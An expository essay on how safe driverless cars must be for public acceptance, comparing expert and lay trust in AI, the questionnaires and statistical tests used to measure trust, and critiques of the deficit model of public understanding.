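A regulator can't tell from a risk rating of +36 how safe a driverless car would have to be for people to accept it. Asking people directly for an acceptable death rate is unlikely to help, since few have one in mind. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, devised an indirect method and tried it on 499 people in China. They randomly assigned each person to judge either human-driven or self-driving traffic. Everyone then saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said whether they could accept each one.

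Fewer people accept a risk as it becomes more frequent. The researchers plotted this relationship for self-driving and human-driven traffic, then compared the death rates that equal shares of people accepted. Self-driving traffic had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven traffic, with 75–80% fewer deaths, for the same share of people to accept it. The researchers treated this as the level people would tolerate. According to Insurance Journal (2018), they proposed a hundredfold improvement on current traffic for the risk to be broadly accepted. That would put driverless cars in the same range as trains and airliners.

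Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar ratio for deaths, 5.5 compared with 4.7 in China. For crashes that only damaged property, the ratio was 3.5 in both countries. Half of the Korean participants would accept a death rate of at most about 1 in 100,000 a year from human driving, but the actual rate was eight times higher. Koreans evidently put up with more risk on the road than they say is acceptable, and they might do the same with driverless cars.

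Liu, Wang and Vincent then studied why people hold the machine to a higher standard. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, and described both as being as safe as the average human driver. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable. Their lower trust in its driving statistically explained this difference, but their greater fear of it did not. This is some of the most direct evidence that trust affects how people judge a known level of risk, although students who answer questions about trust and acceptance one after another may give matching answers.

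American studies have also found demanding standards. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 873 Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in one that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver. Another 872 were asked the same about a human driver from a ride-sharing company. If both were 75% or 90% safer than average, more people would ride with the human driver than in the self-driving car.

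Most of these Americans also thought they drove far better than average. The median participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and people with higher opinions of their own driving demanded safer machines. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) draws on earlier research to explain that the slogan "safer than the average driver" fails because most people don't identify with the average driver. It also cites a finding that pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer from other people's driving, view driverless cars more favourably than drivers do.

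The result also depends on how the question is asked. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports that 56.5% of respondents in a British survey would use a self-driving vehicle that was slightly safer than a "competent and careful" human driver. That is five times the American figure for a 10% improvement, even though a competent and careful driver sounds like a tougher standard than an average one. One probable reason is that the British respondents said yes or no to a described vehicle, while the Americans chose a minimum on a slider from 0% to 100%, which encourages high answers. Only 3.7% of British respondents would use a vehicle slightly less safe than the human driver, and about three-quarters would use one that was much safer.

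Waymo advertises an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes, which would make its cars about five and a half times as safe as human drivers. That would meet the Chinese and Korean standard for injuries, if people believed the figure and thought it applied to their own streets.

### What people in the industry would accept

Surveys rarely ask people who work on driverless vehicles the same questions as the public. In *Driverless Futures?*, Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) gave a shortened version of their public survey to 80 "experts". Of these, 74% had a role in developing the vehicles and the rest described themselves as interested observers. The public most often said that a self-driving vehicle must be safer than the safest human driver, while experts tended to choose a lower threshold.

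| Share of each group | Experts | UK public | US public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that other road users must be able to tell if a vehicle is driving itself | 46% | 86% | 78% |
| Agree that the vehicles need the support of a clear majority of the public | 12% | 76% | 70% |
| Reject regulation by the technology companies | 77% | 30% | 25% |
| Agree that "there will always be some road casualties" | 46% | 77% | 69% |

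The last row helps to explain the experts' lower threshold. Experts were less willing than the public to regard road deaths as inevitable, and 61% of them named reducing deaths and serious injuries as one of their top two priorities for transport, compared with 33% of the UK public. To someone who thinks machines can solve the problem of road deaths, waiting for a near-perfect machine means more people will die. A 2017 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made a similar argument, estimating that introducing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

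A member of the public can accept that arithmetic and still object, because a driverless car may kill people whom a human driver would not have killed, and who may not have agreed to share the road with it. In the UK survey by Tennant and colleagues, 55% of 4,860 people said they would be uncomfortable using the roads alongside self-driving vehicles, almost as many as the 58% who would be uncomfortable riding in one.

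The researchers recruited a small sample of experts from people they knew and from specialist online forums. Almost 90% of the experts were men. On average, the experts were as enthusiastic as the most technologically optimistic 10% of men in the public surveys, so the comparison can't show whether working on the vehicles makes people confident in them or whether people who are already confident choose the work.

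### Expertise, or age, sex and education?

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared the two groups. They found little evidence that experts judged risk differently because of their expertise, or that they judged it more accurately. The experts were probably more often male and better educated than the lay participants, and both characteristics are related to how people rate risk. None of the studies had matched its groups on such characteristics, and most had not checked the accuracy of anyone's judgements.

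Brauner and colleagues' study is open to the same criticism:

| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 78% | 48% |
| Median age | 36.5 | 51 |
| Education | All academic researchers | Mixed |
| Country | 77 of 119 from Germany | All in Germany |
| Language of the survey | English | German |

The researchers checked that the unequal group sizes did not distort their results, but their published comparison does not adjust for age, sex or education. The evidence therefore does not fully support their claim that expertise "significantly influences" the ratings. The study shows that academic AI researchers and the German public rate AI differently, but some unknown part of that difference may be unrelated to knowledge of AI.

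Sex alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since giving male and female experts equal weight shrank Pew's 39-point gap by only about a sixth. Age and education could explain more. Brauner and colleagues have published their data, so another team could compare the German experts with German members of the public of similar age, sex and education. The two groups would still differ in one important way, because AI researchers' careers depend on the technology. Employment can affect experts' judgement even within one profession. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) found in *Intuitive toxicology* that toxicologists in industry, universities and government judged chemical risks differently.

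Some differences remain when the groups are matched more closely. *Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots, who had flown an average of 2,412 hours, with 28 trainees, who had averaged 55. All were Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. Both groups rated the riskiness of 13 incidents, and the trainees gave significantly higher ratings to five of them, including electrical failure and birdstrikes. The experienced pilots' ratings also corresponded more closely to how often the incidents happened. Chance alone would be expected to produce fewer than one significant difference in 13 comparisons, but only the result for electrical failure would pass a strict correction for making that many comparisons. The experienced pilots were also about 11 years older on average, so the study could not separate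 the effects of experience and age.

Pilots are well placed to learn about risk because, after an accident, investigators work out the causes and send a report to every unit. Thomson and colleagues cite a theory that experts judge well only when the task resembles their daily work and they can learn from accurate feedback. Without those conditions, professionals may be no better than anyone else. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) found that professional risk assessors and lay people were both fairly good at ranking causes of death by likelihood, and that the professionals had only a modest advantage overall.

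AI researchers who rate the personal risk of machines running companies in ten years' time have had no feedback on such judgements, so the theory gives no reason to expect their ratings to be more accurate than a lay person's. It gives more reason to listen to a crash investigator about how driverless cars fail.

### Four profiles within the public

Averages for the public can also mislead by combining people with very different views. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, reanalysed the August 2024 survey that supplied the public half of Pew's comparison. Their latent class analysis sorted people into groups by the pattern of their answers to nine questions. Six asked how concerned people were about particular risks, such as job losses and the misuse of personal information, and the other three covered excitement, trust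 and regulation.

| Profile | Share of the public | Typical answers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about most risks; 68% would not trust AI with important decisions |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about nearly everything; 79% would not trust it |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned"; 46% would not trust it and 35% were unsure |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed or low concern; 38% would trust it |

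In the smallest group, the AI Ambivalent, 44% were more excited than concerned about AI, close to the 47% of Pew's experts and well above the 11% of the public as a whole. About one in ten Americans therefore has roughly the experts' outlook, while nearly three in ten are much further from it than the average American. If an exhibition or workshop attracted mainly the AI Ambivalent, its participants would already differ little from the experts.

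Men's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists were about twice women's. People over 65 were less likely to be in either the least or the most concerned group, so concern did not simply rise with age. Together, age, sex, education, politics and the other background characteristics only weakly predicted which group a person belonged to. This weakens the case that demographics explain the whole expert–public gap, although the survey included too few experts to test that directly.

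The Moderate Skeptics were slightly more inclined than any other group to think humans drive better than AI, even though the Extreme Alarm group was more alarmed about AI in general. Rafe and colleagues suggest that trust matters more than concern here, but their figures don't fit that explanation well. The Extreme Alarm group distrusted AI much more than the Moderate Skeptics did, yet rated AI driving more favourably.

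The number of groups is partly the researchers' choice. The statistical fit kept improving up to seven groups, the most they tried, but they chose four because the five-group version included a group with only 1.5% of respondents. An earlier analysis of American attitudes by Bao and colleagues, who also asked about benefits, produced five groups. Three of the four groups differ mainly in whether people chose "somewhat", "very" or "extremely" concerned, so they may be levels of worry rather than distinct ways of thinking. Even so, they show how widely public concern varies. Sorting experts with the same model would show how much their concern varies too, and which members of the public they most resemble.

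## Checking whether the two groups mean the same thing by trust

People sometimes interpret the same words differently, so a comparison of experts with the public may compare answers to different questions. In *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, Inie (2024) asked more than 450 people which of two fictional systems they would be more likely to trust. One pair was a driverless lorry and a driverless overnight bus. Many people preferred the bus because they assumed it would have a driver, although none of the descriptions mentioned one. Another respondent favoured a system because it "doesn't use neural networks", but its description said "weighted networks", Inie's substitute term for neural networks. A machine-learning researcher would probably have recognised the technology.

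The two groups may also interpret the statements in trust questionnaires differently. When rating how far a driverless taxi "provides security", an engineer may think of hackers, while a passenger may think of getting home unharmed. Researchers can look for such differences statistically if the questionnaire has several items, or they can ask people in interviews what they had in mind.

### Trust questionnaires

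The most widely used trust questionnaire dates from the 1990s. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) describe how they developed it in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English helped compile a list of 96 words connected with trust or distrust. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and 30 people judged the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of 30 of the words. The researchers grouped the words that people found alike and wrote 12 statements from the groups, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Respondents usually rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the questionnaire in a journal in 2000.

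All the participants were native English speakers from a university community, and none of them rated an actual machine. In *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database's catalogue of questionnaires about people and robots, expert reviewers object that participants judged words, while the finished questionnaire consists of statements. The reviewers could not tell whether anybody had tested the statements.

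Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposites, because words that scored high for one scored low for the other (a correlation of about −0.95). Many later researchers therefore reverse the answers to the five negative statements and average all 12 into one score. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested that practice on 1,485 Americans. Each participant watched one video of a driverless car and one of a chatbot. The system worked properly in one video and failed in the other, where the car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian or the chatbot gave absurd answers. A model with a single scale from distrust to trust fitted the answers badly. A model with separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though one of its three fit measures still missed the usual standard. The two scores had a correlation of −0.70, so people who trusted a system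 more usually distrusted it less, but with many exceptions.

A single score can hide a difference between an expert and a member of the public. Suppose a passenger who knows nothing about driverless taxis answers 1 to all seven trust statements and all five distrust statements, because he has no grounds for either. Reverse-scoring turns his distrust answers into 7s, so his average is (7 × 1 + 5 × 7) ÷ 12 = 3.5. An engineer who has seen the car do some things well and others badly averages 4 on the trust statements and 5.2 on the distrust statements, which becomes 2.8 when reversed. Her score is (7 × 4 + 5 × 2.8) ÷ 12, which is also 3.5. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, which would show that he has no opinion and she has a mixed one. They concede that negative wording may produce some of the split, since people sometimes misread negative statements.

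The questionnaire may also inflate trust scores. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that it skews answers towards positive ratings. If the skew affects experts and the public equally, the gap between them stays the same, but a score just above the midpoint is poor evidence that either group trusts the system.

The scale does at least respond to differences between good and bad systems. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, asked Americans to rate AI systems from short descriptions. A self-driving car that performed well scored 4.55 on average, and one that performed badly scored 2.95. Changing the car's integrity, meaning whether it operated fairly and in line with the user's goals, had a similar effect (4.78 against 3.03). McGrath and colleagues also produced a version with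 three statements: that the respondent is confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. Scores on this version also fell when an AI assistant acted with less integrity. But none of its statements is about integrity, so a low score can't show whether someone doubts the machine's competence or its honesty.

Newer questionnaires separate kinds of trust, though they differ in what they include. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an 11-item scale by Choung and colleagues that distinguishes "functionality trust" from "human-like trust", which covers benevolence and integrity. *From tools to thieves* (2025) built its trust index from the beliefs that AI will be accurate, that it will be safe and secure, and that it will have a positive effect on most people. The last belief is close to the general optimism that Pew measured, so a gap between experts and the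 public on this index would partly repeat the gap in attitude.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, developed a 22-item scale with four parts: affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, and perceived risk. The perceived risk items include four of the five statements that Jian and colleagues wrote to measure distrust, nearly word for word, with "AI" in place of "system". Anyone comparing two studies should therefore read the items as well as the labels. The scale would be a poor fit for driverless taxis, since one item is "AI is my close friend". Their second survey also excluded people who had never used generative AI, but a public sample for a taxi study would include many people who have never ridden in a driverless taxi.

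### Measurement invariance

A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its items relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in both groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives a formal definition from Meredith (1993):

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is a person's answer, ξ is how much they really trust the system, and g is their group. The equation means that two people who trust the system equally are equally likely to give each answer, even if one is an engineer and the other a passenger.

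Nobody can observe ξ directly, so researchers estimate it with factor analysis, a technique that looks for a few underlying attitudes behind many answers. It assumes that each answer follows a simple formula:

answer = intercept + (loading × trust) + noise

The loading is how steeply answers to an item rise with trust. The intercept is the average answer from people at a fixed reference level of trust. Researchers first fit the formula to both groups without requiring any numbers to match. Then they force the loadings to be equal across the groups, then the intercepts, then the noise, and check after each step how much worse the formula fits. Sun and colleagues used common limits for two measures of fit. The CFI, which is 1 for a perfect fit, should fall by no more than 0.010, and the RMSEA, which is 0 for a perfect fit, should rise by no more than 0.015.

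| Level | What both groups share | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong together | Whether both groups divide trust into the same parts |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly trust goes with something else, such as experience of riding in driverless cars |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average trust, and so the size of the gap |
| Strict | The noise as well | How widely raw scores vary within each group |

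If even the configural level fails, the questionnaire is in effect measuring different things in the two groups, and the researchers should describe each group's answers separately. If the metric level holds but the scalar level fails, they can report that people who have ridden in a driverless car tend to trust the cars more in both groups, but not that experts trust the cars 1.2 points more than the public does.

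The item "I am familiar with the system" shows how intercepts can differ. An engineer who works on the taxi might answer 7 and a passenger 2, even if they trust it equally and give the same answers to the other 11 statements. The engineer's average would then be 5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.42 points higher, about a quarter of the difference that McGrath and colleagues found between a good and a bad self-driving car. This item also had the weakest relationship with the rest of the questionnaire in their results, which is another reason to doubt it. Other items can bias an engineer's score downward. An engineer paid to look for faults may agree that she is "wary of the system" even if she trusts it enough to ride home in it.

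*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reports scalar invariance between students of science and technology and students of other subjects, with a change in CFI of at most 0.002. This is encouraging for comparisons across technical training, but the questionnaire measures reliance rather than trust, and studying science or technology does not make a student an AI expert. Sun and colleagues' scale was fully invariant between men and women. Its loadings also matched between China and the United States, but some intercepts did not, so the researchers let those intercepts differ, a common adjustment called partial invariance.

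In *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, Yang and Ma (2026) reanalysed answers about trust in scientists from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. The loadings matched but the intercepts did not, and partial invariance gave no usable result. Yang and Ma then used alignment, a method that looks for the solution with the fewest large mismatches between groups, but it worked for only two of the four parts of the questionnaire. With the new scores, 62 of the 68 places changed rank, typically by three positions, although the overall order stayed much the same. A link between trust in scientists and populist attitudes also disappeared.

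Most of that change came from dropping half the questionnaire. When Yang and Ma used the two remaining parts without aligning the scores, 62 places still changed rank. Aligning the scores then moved 36 places, typically by one position.

Researchers disagree about how serious a failed test is. Yang and Ma cite both sides. Welzel and colleagues think the problem is overstated and that comparisons can be valid despite some mismatch. Meuleman and colleagues reply that mismatches can be hard to tell from real differences between groups. Simple arithmetic can show how much a mismatch could matter in a particular case. On a scale from 1 to 7, one faulty item out of 12 can shift an average by at most half a point. That could explain all of a 0.3-point gap between experts and the public, but only part of a two-point gap. A study whose questionnaire fails the test can therefore report the gap with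 and without the suspect items, and the gap on each item separately.

The test requires more experts than most studies have. Scharowski and colleagues followed a rule of thumb of 20 responses for each number estimated. The 12-item questionnaire with separate trust and distrust scores has 37 such numbers in each group (12 loadings, 12 intercepts, 12 noise variances and one correlation), so it requires about 740 experts. The three-item version has nine, so it requires about 180. At Pew's response rate of 12%, a team would have to invite roughly 6,200 experts for the long version or 1,500 for the short one. Brauner and colleagues surveyed 119 experts, too few for either version. Pew had enough experts but asked only one question about respondents' own trust in AI, and the test requires several items about the same attitude.

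Passing the test doesn't prove that the groups have the same thing in mind. Suppose every expert answers every item with the taxi's braking in mind, and every passenger answers with the company in mind. If this shifts all the answers by a similar amount, the model will register the shift as a real difference in trust and the questionnaire will pass. Researchers have to ask people what they were thinking about when they answered.

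### The reasons people give for trusting AI

In November and December 2023, Inie surveyed people in more than 30 countries. Participants compared eight pairs of fictional systems, including drones, legal advisers and shopping assistants, and could explain each choice in their own words. Inie sorted about 3,000 explanations into themes.

Many people explained their trust by saying how useful the system would be. One chose a restaurant recommender because she loved food. This is a reason for wanting a system, and says little about willingness to depend on it when something could go wrong. Among explanations that did bear on trustworthiness, Inie found four lines of reasoning:

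- People trusted a system more if a human controlled it or checked its output, because they thought machines could not perform as well as humans.
- Some wanted the human to be a qualified expert. They would trust legal software used by a lawyer over the same kind of software used by a juror, who could not tell when it was wrong.
- Others were suspicious of anything called AI, often because of privacy, and preferred whichever system would do less damage if it failed.
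- Others judged whether the task suited a computer. They often disagreed on the answer: one person thought language was easy for machines because words have settled meanings, and another thought it was hard because of accents and dialects.

Researchers and policymakers often write about fairness and ethics in AI, but "fair" and "ethic" appeared only three times each in these explanations. Inie suggests that such concerns either matter less to people's trust or go by other names in ordinary speech. Another possible explanation is that the survey's instructions defined trust partly as expecting "more correct or more helpful output", which steers people towards performance and away from fairness. Respondents also had to choose between two systems, which produced many answers of the "less bad" kind.

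The results can't show how common each line of reasoning is, and Inie chose not to count them. Participants came from an online panel in which Europeans and South Africans were over-represented. Inie also didn't survey a separate group of experts, so the study covers only the public's side of the comparison.

### The mental models method

The mental models method compares what experts and the public believe about a risk. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman set it out in *Risk Communication* (2002), mainly for hazards such as radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses. Some people they interviewed believed that radon contaminates a house permanently, which could persuade someone that repairs were pointless. In fact it decays quickly, so stopping more from entering solves the problem. A questionnaire about how worried people were would have missed this belief.

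For driverless taxis, a team would work through the method as follows.

1. Experts help to draw an influence diagram, a chart in which arrows connect causes to effects. Heavy rain might lead to poor sensor readings, then to late braking, then to a collision. The team can gather these accounts through interviews or in a workshop, as The Shape of Trust project did.
2. Interviewers talk to perhaps 20 or 30 lay people. They begin with an open request such as "Tell me about driverless taxis" and follow up whatever the person raises, so that they don't put the experts' ideas into anyone's head.
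3. Coders break the transcripts into statements and match each one to the diagram.
4. The team lists what is missing (in the diagram, but no interviewee raised it), mistaken (contrary to the diagram) or added (raised by interviewees, but absent from the diagram).
5. A survey of a larger sample, with closed questions about these beliefs, measures how common each one is.

Some of the comments Inie's respondents made about driverless vehicles show how the coding would work, although she did not use this method. The codes below would apply if vehicle engineers had drawn a diagram covering sensors, software, weather and collisions.

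| What the respondent wrote, in brief | Code |
|---|---|
| The bus could injure or kill people if it makes a mistake | Matches the diagram |
| Both a human and AI will be involved in the bus's decisions | Mistaken, if the bus runs without human help |
| The "trolley problem", a dilemma about whom to sacrifice in a crash, could be an issue | Added |
| She would not trust anything driverless | No code: an attitude without a cause |

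The second code depends on the diagram. Some driverless services employ remote staff who help a vehicle when it gets stuck, so if the diagram included them, the respondent would be partly right.

The interviews are meant to identify which beliefs people hold, and the survey to measure how common each belief is. If 10% of people hold a belief and all of them would mention it in an interview, the chance that it comes up at least once in 20 interviews is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only half of them would mention it, the chance falls to about 64%. Twenty interviews will therefore reveal most common beliefs, but two mentions in 20 are weak evidence that 10% of the public holds the belief mentioned.

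Measuring the public against an expert diagram can bring back the deficit model, because coding ideas as "missing" or "mistaken" assumes that the diagram is correct. That assumption is reasonable for how fast radon decays, but less so for whether a taxi company will sell its passengers' travel records, which vehicle engineers may never have considered. When several interviewees add the same concern, the team should ask whether the diagram is incomplete. It can also draw a diagram from the lay interviews and code the experts' statements against it, which would show what the experts leave out.

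### Checking that coders agree

This analysis depends on coders interpreting statements the same way, so two people should code the same statements independently, and the team should report how closely they agree. For example, both coders could read 100 statements and mark whether each expresses the belief that a human is watching over the vehicle.

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent |
|---|---|---|
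| Coder A: present | 40 | 10 |
| Coder A: absent | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 statements, but they would have agreed on many by luck. Each coder marked half the statements as present. If they had done so at random, they would both have said "present" a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both "absent" another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

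κ = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a widely used convention, 0.6 is at the top of the "moderate" range. The coders should discuss the 20 statements they disagreed on, clarify their definitions and test their agreement again on new statements.

Kappa matters most for rare beliefs, because percentage agreement can be high even when the coders never identify the belief in the same statement. Suppose each coder marks the belief as present in only 10 of the 100 statements, with no overlap. They still agree on 80 statements, but only that the belief is absent. Chance agreement is (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11.

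Coders comparing experts with the public should not know which group a statement came from, since they may read an engineer's vague remark more generously than a passenger's. The team should also calculate kappa separately for each group. If coders agree about experts' statements but disagree about lay ones, some of the apparent gap may come from the coding. Inie's paper reports no agreement figure, so readers can't tell whether a second person would have found the same four lines of reasoning.

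### Designers and engineers

A single expert diagram assumes that experts agree with each other. Larsson and Jönelid (2023) examined this assumption for autonomous cars in *Finding differences in perspectives between designers and engineers*, a bachelor's thesis at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden. They interviewed three designers and three engineers, for about half an hour each, on transparency, reliability and safety.

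Engineers and designers both considered safety highly important, but they differed most over transparency. One engineer wanted the vehicle certified and said, "The end user does not need to know how it works." The designers thought explaining the car's behaviour to users was essential to earning their trust. Engineers considered a car reliable once it had passed the relevant tests, while designers first wanted to see it perform among ordinary road users, and one suggested waiting about a year. An engineer and a designer could therefore both agree that "the system is reliable" based on quite different evidence.

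One designer said she would find it very difficult to sit in a car with no driver to brake or swerve. Many passengers would recognise that worry, so she may be closer to the public than to the engineers on this point. But she specialised in how information technology affects people and organisations, particularly in rural areas, and Larsson and Jönelid decided for themselves who counted as a designer. Her difference from the engineers may have as much to do with knowledge of cars as with profession.

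The thesis offers ideas to test rather than evidence about the two professions. Even if a third of engineers cared strongly about explaining the car to its users, a random group of three would include none of them about 30% of the time. One of the three engineers came close to the designers' view, saying that transparency means being able to "explain why things happen". The interviewers also chose the three topics in advance, so they were less likely to hear about others, such as who pays after a crash.

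A team that suspects engineers and designers mean different things by trust can draw a separate diagram with each group, then code the public's statements against both. For example, a passenger might refuse to ride until the taxis have spent a year on local streets, a belief that might be missing from the engineers' diagram but present on the designers'.

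## What would count as closing the gap, and how to test for it

Suppose visitors to an exhibition rate their trust in driverless taxis at 4 out of 7 on the way in and 5 on the way out, while experts stay at 6. The gap has halved, but that is an improvement only if the taxis deserve the extra trust. Organisers who assume that more public trust is always better are usually relying on the deficit model, which combines three claims:

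- The public knows less about the technology than experts do.
- People who learn more about it will trust it more.
- Experts' level of trust is the right one, so the public should move towards it.

Each claim could be true while the others are false. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, has long criticised scientists for treating them as one. Wynne (2006), in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science*, dates the first explicit statements of the model to the 1970s, when scientists contrasted the "real" risk of nuclear power with the risk the public "perceived". A House of Lords committee abandoned the model in 2000, but Wynne argues that scientific institutions keep reinventing it by changing what the public supposedly lacks. Different versions say that people don't know the facts, don't understand that science can't promise zero risk, or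 don't appreciate the benefits. An organiser who expects visitors to trust a taxi company once it has explained its motives is using one of these newer versions.

### The public usually does know less

Wynne cites European surveys from the 1990s in which more than 30% of people appeared to believe that only genetically modified tomatoes contain genes. He accepts that such gaps in knowledge exist and says that scientists have them too, but he objects to using them to explain why people oppose a technology. Someone can know that every tomato contains genes and still object to the company that sells the seed.

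Who seems ignorant also depends on who sets the test. A night-shift nurse may know better than a vehicle engineer which streets are unsafe for a drop-off at four in the morning.

### Knowledge and trust are only loosely related

People who know more about science tend to be more positive about science in general, but the relationship is weak. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, analysed a survey of 149,014 people and found a positive relationship in 143 of 144 countries, the exception being Morocco. After adjusting for income, education and other characteristics, they found that people one standard deviation higher in scientific literacy were only 0.158 standard deviations more positive in attitude. Allum and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, combined 193 earlier surveys and found a similar figure,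 0.14. If 0.158 is treated as a simple correlation, knowledge accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in attitudes (0.158² ≈ 0.025).

The literacy test was crude, since one of its three questions was whether people had ever heard of a vaccine. A better test might show a stronger relationship. The result is also weak evidence about any one technology. Allum and colleagues found that the relationship varied more between fields of science than between cultures, and Sturgis and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about biofuels saw more risk in them.

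People who know less about AI are sometimes keener to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, and all of them chose people who knew more about AI. The paper's seven studies instead linked lower AI literacy to greater receptivity. In one, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and then rated how far they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Every ten additional correct answers were associated with a usage rating about half a point lower.

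Tully and colleagues attribute this to a sense of magic. People who scored lower on the tests were more likely to see AI as magical and feel awe at it, which statistically accounted for their greater interest in using it. They were more interested even though they thought AI less capable and feared it more. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) raises the concern that promoting AI's "magic" could lead people to overestimate it. An exhibition that presents a driverless car as a marvel runs the same risk.

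These findings may not apply to driverless taxis. Willingness to use a chatbot is not the same as trust. The pattern also reversed for tasks that don't seem to need distinctly human qualities, which people who knew more about AI were keener to give to it. Driving is probably closer to those tasks than writing a love poem is. The comparison between countries is weaker than the other studies because it covered only 27 countries and measured literacy partly by counting AI jobs and online programming activity, which describe a country's specialists better than its public.

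None of this shows how teaching people about AI affects their trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a randomised experiment on 500 people. Of these, 384 received cards explaining the risks of AI chatbots, such as convincing false statements, and the other 116 saw only a generic disclaimer. Everyone then looked at the same sample conversations about health. Average trust in chatbots for health information was 2.73 out of 5 with the cards and 3.13 without them. Without the cards, the people who knew least about AI trusted it most, and the cards reduced their trust the most. Information narrowed the trust gap here by lowering trust, whereas the deficit model predicts that information raises it.

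The finding about who changed most is tentative, because it comes from a two-question knowledge test and was one of several exploratory comparisons. The overall fall in trust is better supported, and it fits the content of the cards, which were about risks. Cards about a system's successes might well have raised trust, so no one can predict the effect of "information" without knowing what it is about.

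### Familiarity can raise trust or lower it

Organisers often hope that contact with a machine will build trust when facts have not. Across the studies they reviewed, Biały and colleagues found that exposure to AI and familiarity with it were consistently associated with more trust. This doesn't establish that exposure causes trust, since people who already like a technology are more likely to try it. In Denmark, an index of AI literacy rose to 0.56 by late 2025 while an index of trust in AI stayed at 0.41, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania*.

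Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues (2023), in *Adopting AI*, compared experience with knowledge in a 2020 survey of 1,000 Americans. People who used AI at home or work were more likely to support driverless vehicles, but people who answered questions about AI correctly were not. The researchers suspect that the questions were too hard. People used to letting someone else drive were also more supportive. More than 60% of those who had used a ride-sharing app supported driverless vehicles, compared with 42% of those who had never used one.

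Horowitz and colleagues also argue that familiarity with a task can make people reluctant to hand it to a machine, because they are used to being in control. Their own evidence for this is weak. People without a driving licence were slightly more supportive of driverless vehicles than people with one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Trust may not rise or fall steadily with knowledge. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) summarises research in which novices tended to reject AI, people with moderate knowledge had the best-calibrated trust, and very heavy users sometimes relied on AI too much. This is hard to reconcile with Tully and colleagues' finding that people who knew least were keenest on AI, unless fear dominates in some settings and wonder in others. An organiser can't assume that a lecture or a ride will raise trust, and should measure whether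 trust rises or falls after each.

### Experts can trust too much

The best-known case against treating expert confidence as the standard comes from sheep farming. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) used in-depth interviews with farmers to reconstruct what followed. Scientists first said that the fallout would have no effect. On 20 June the government banned the sale of sheep from the area, with assurances that the ban would last three weeks. It then extended the ban indefinitely, and about 150 farms were still restricted years later.

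The scientists had based their predictions on clay soils, which trap caesium. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. The scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that might reduce contamination. Farmers warned them that hill sheep lose condition when fenced in. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiments for the reason the farmers had given.

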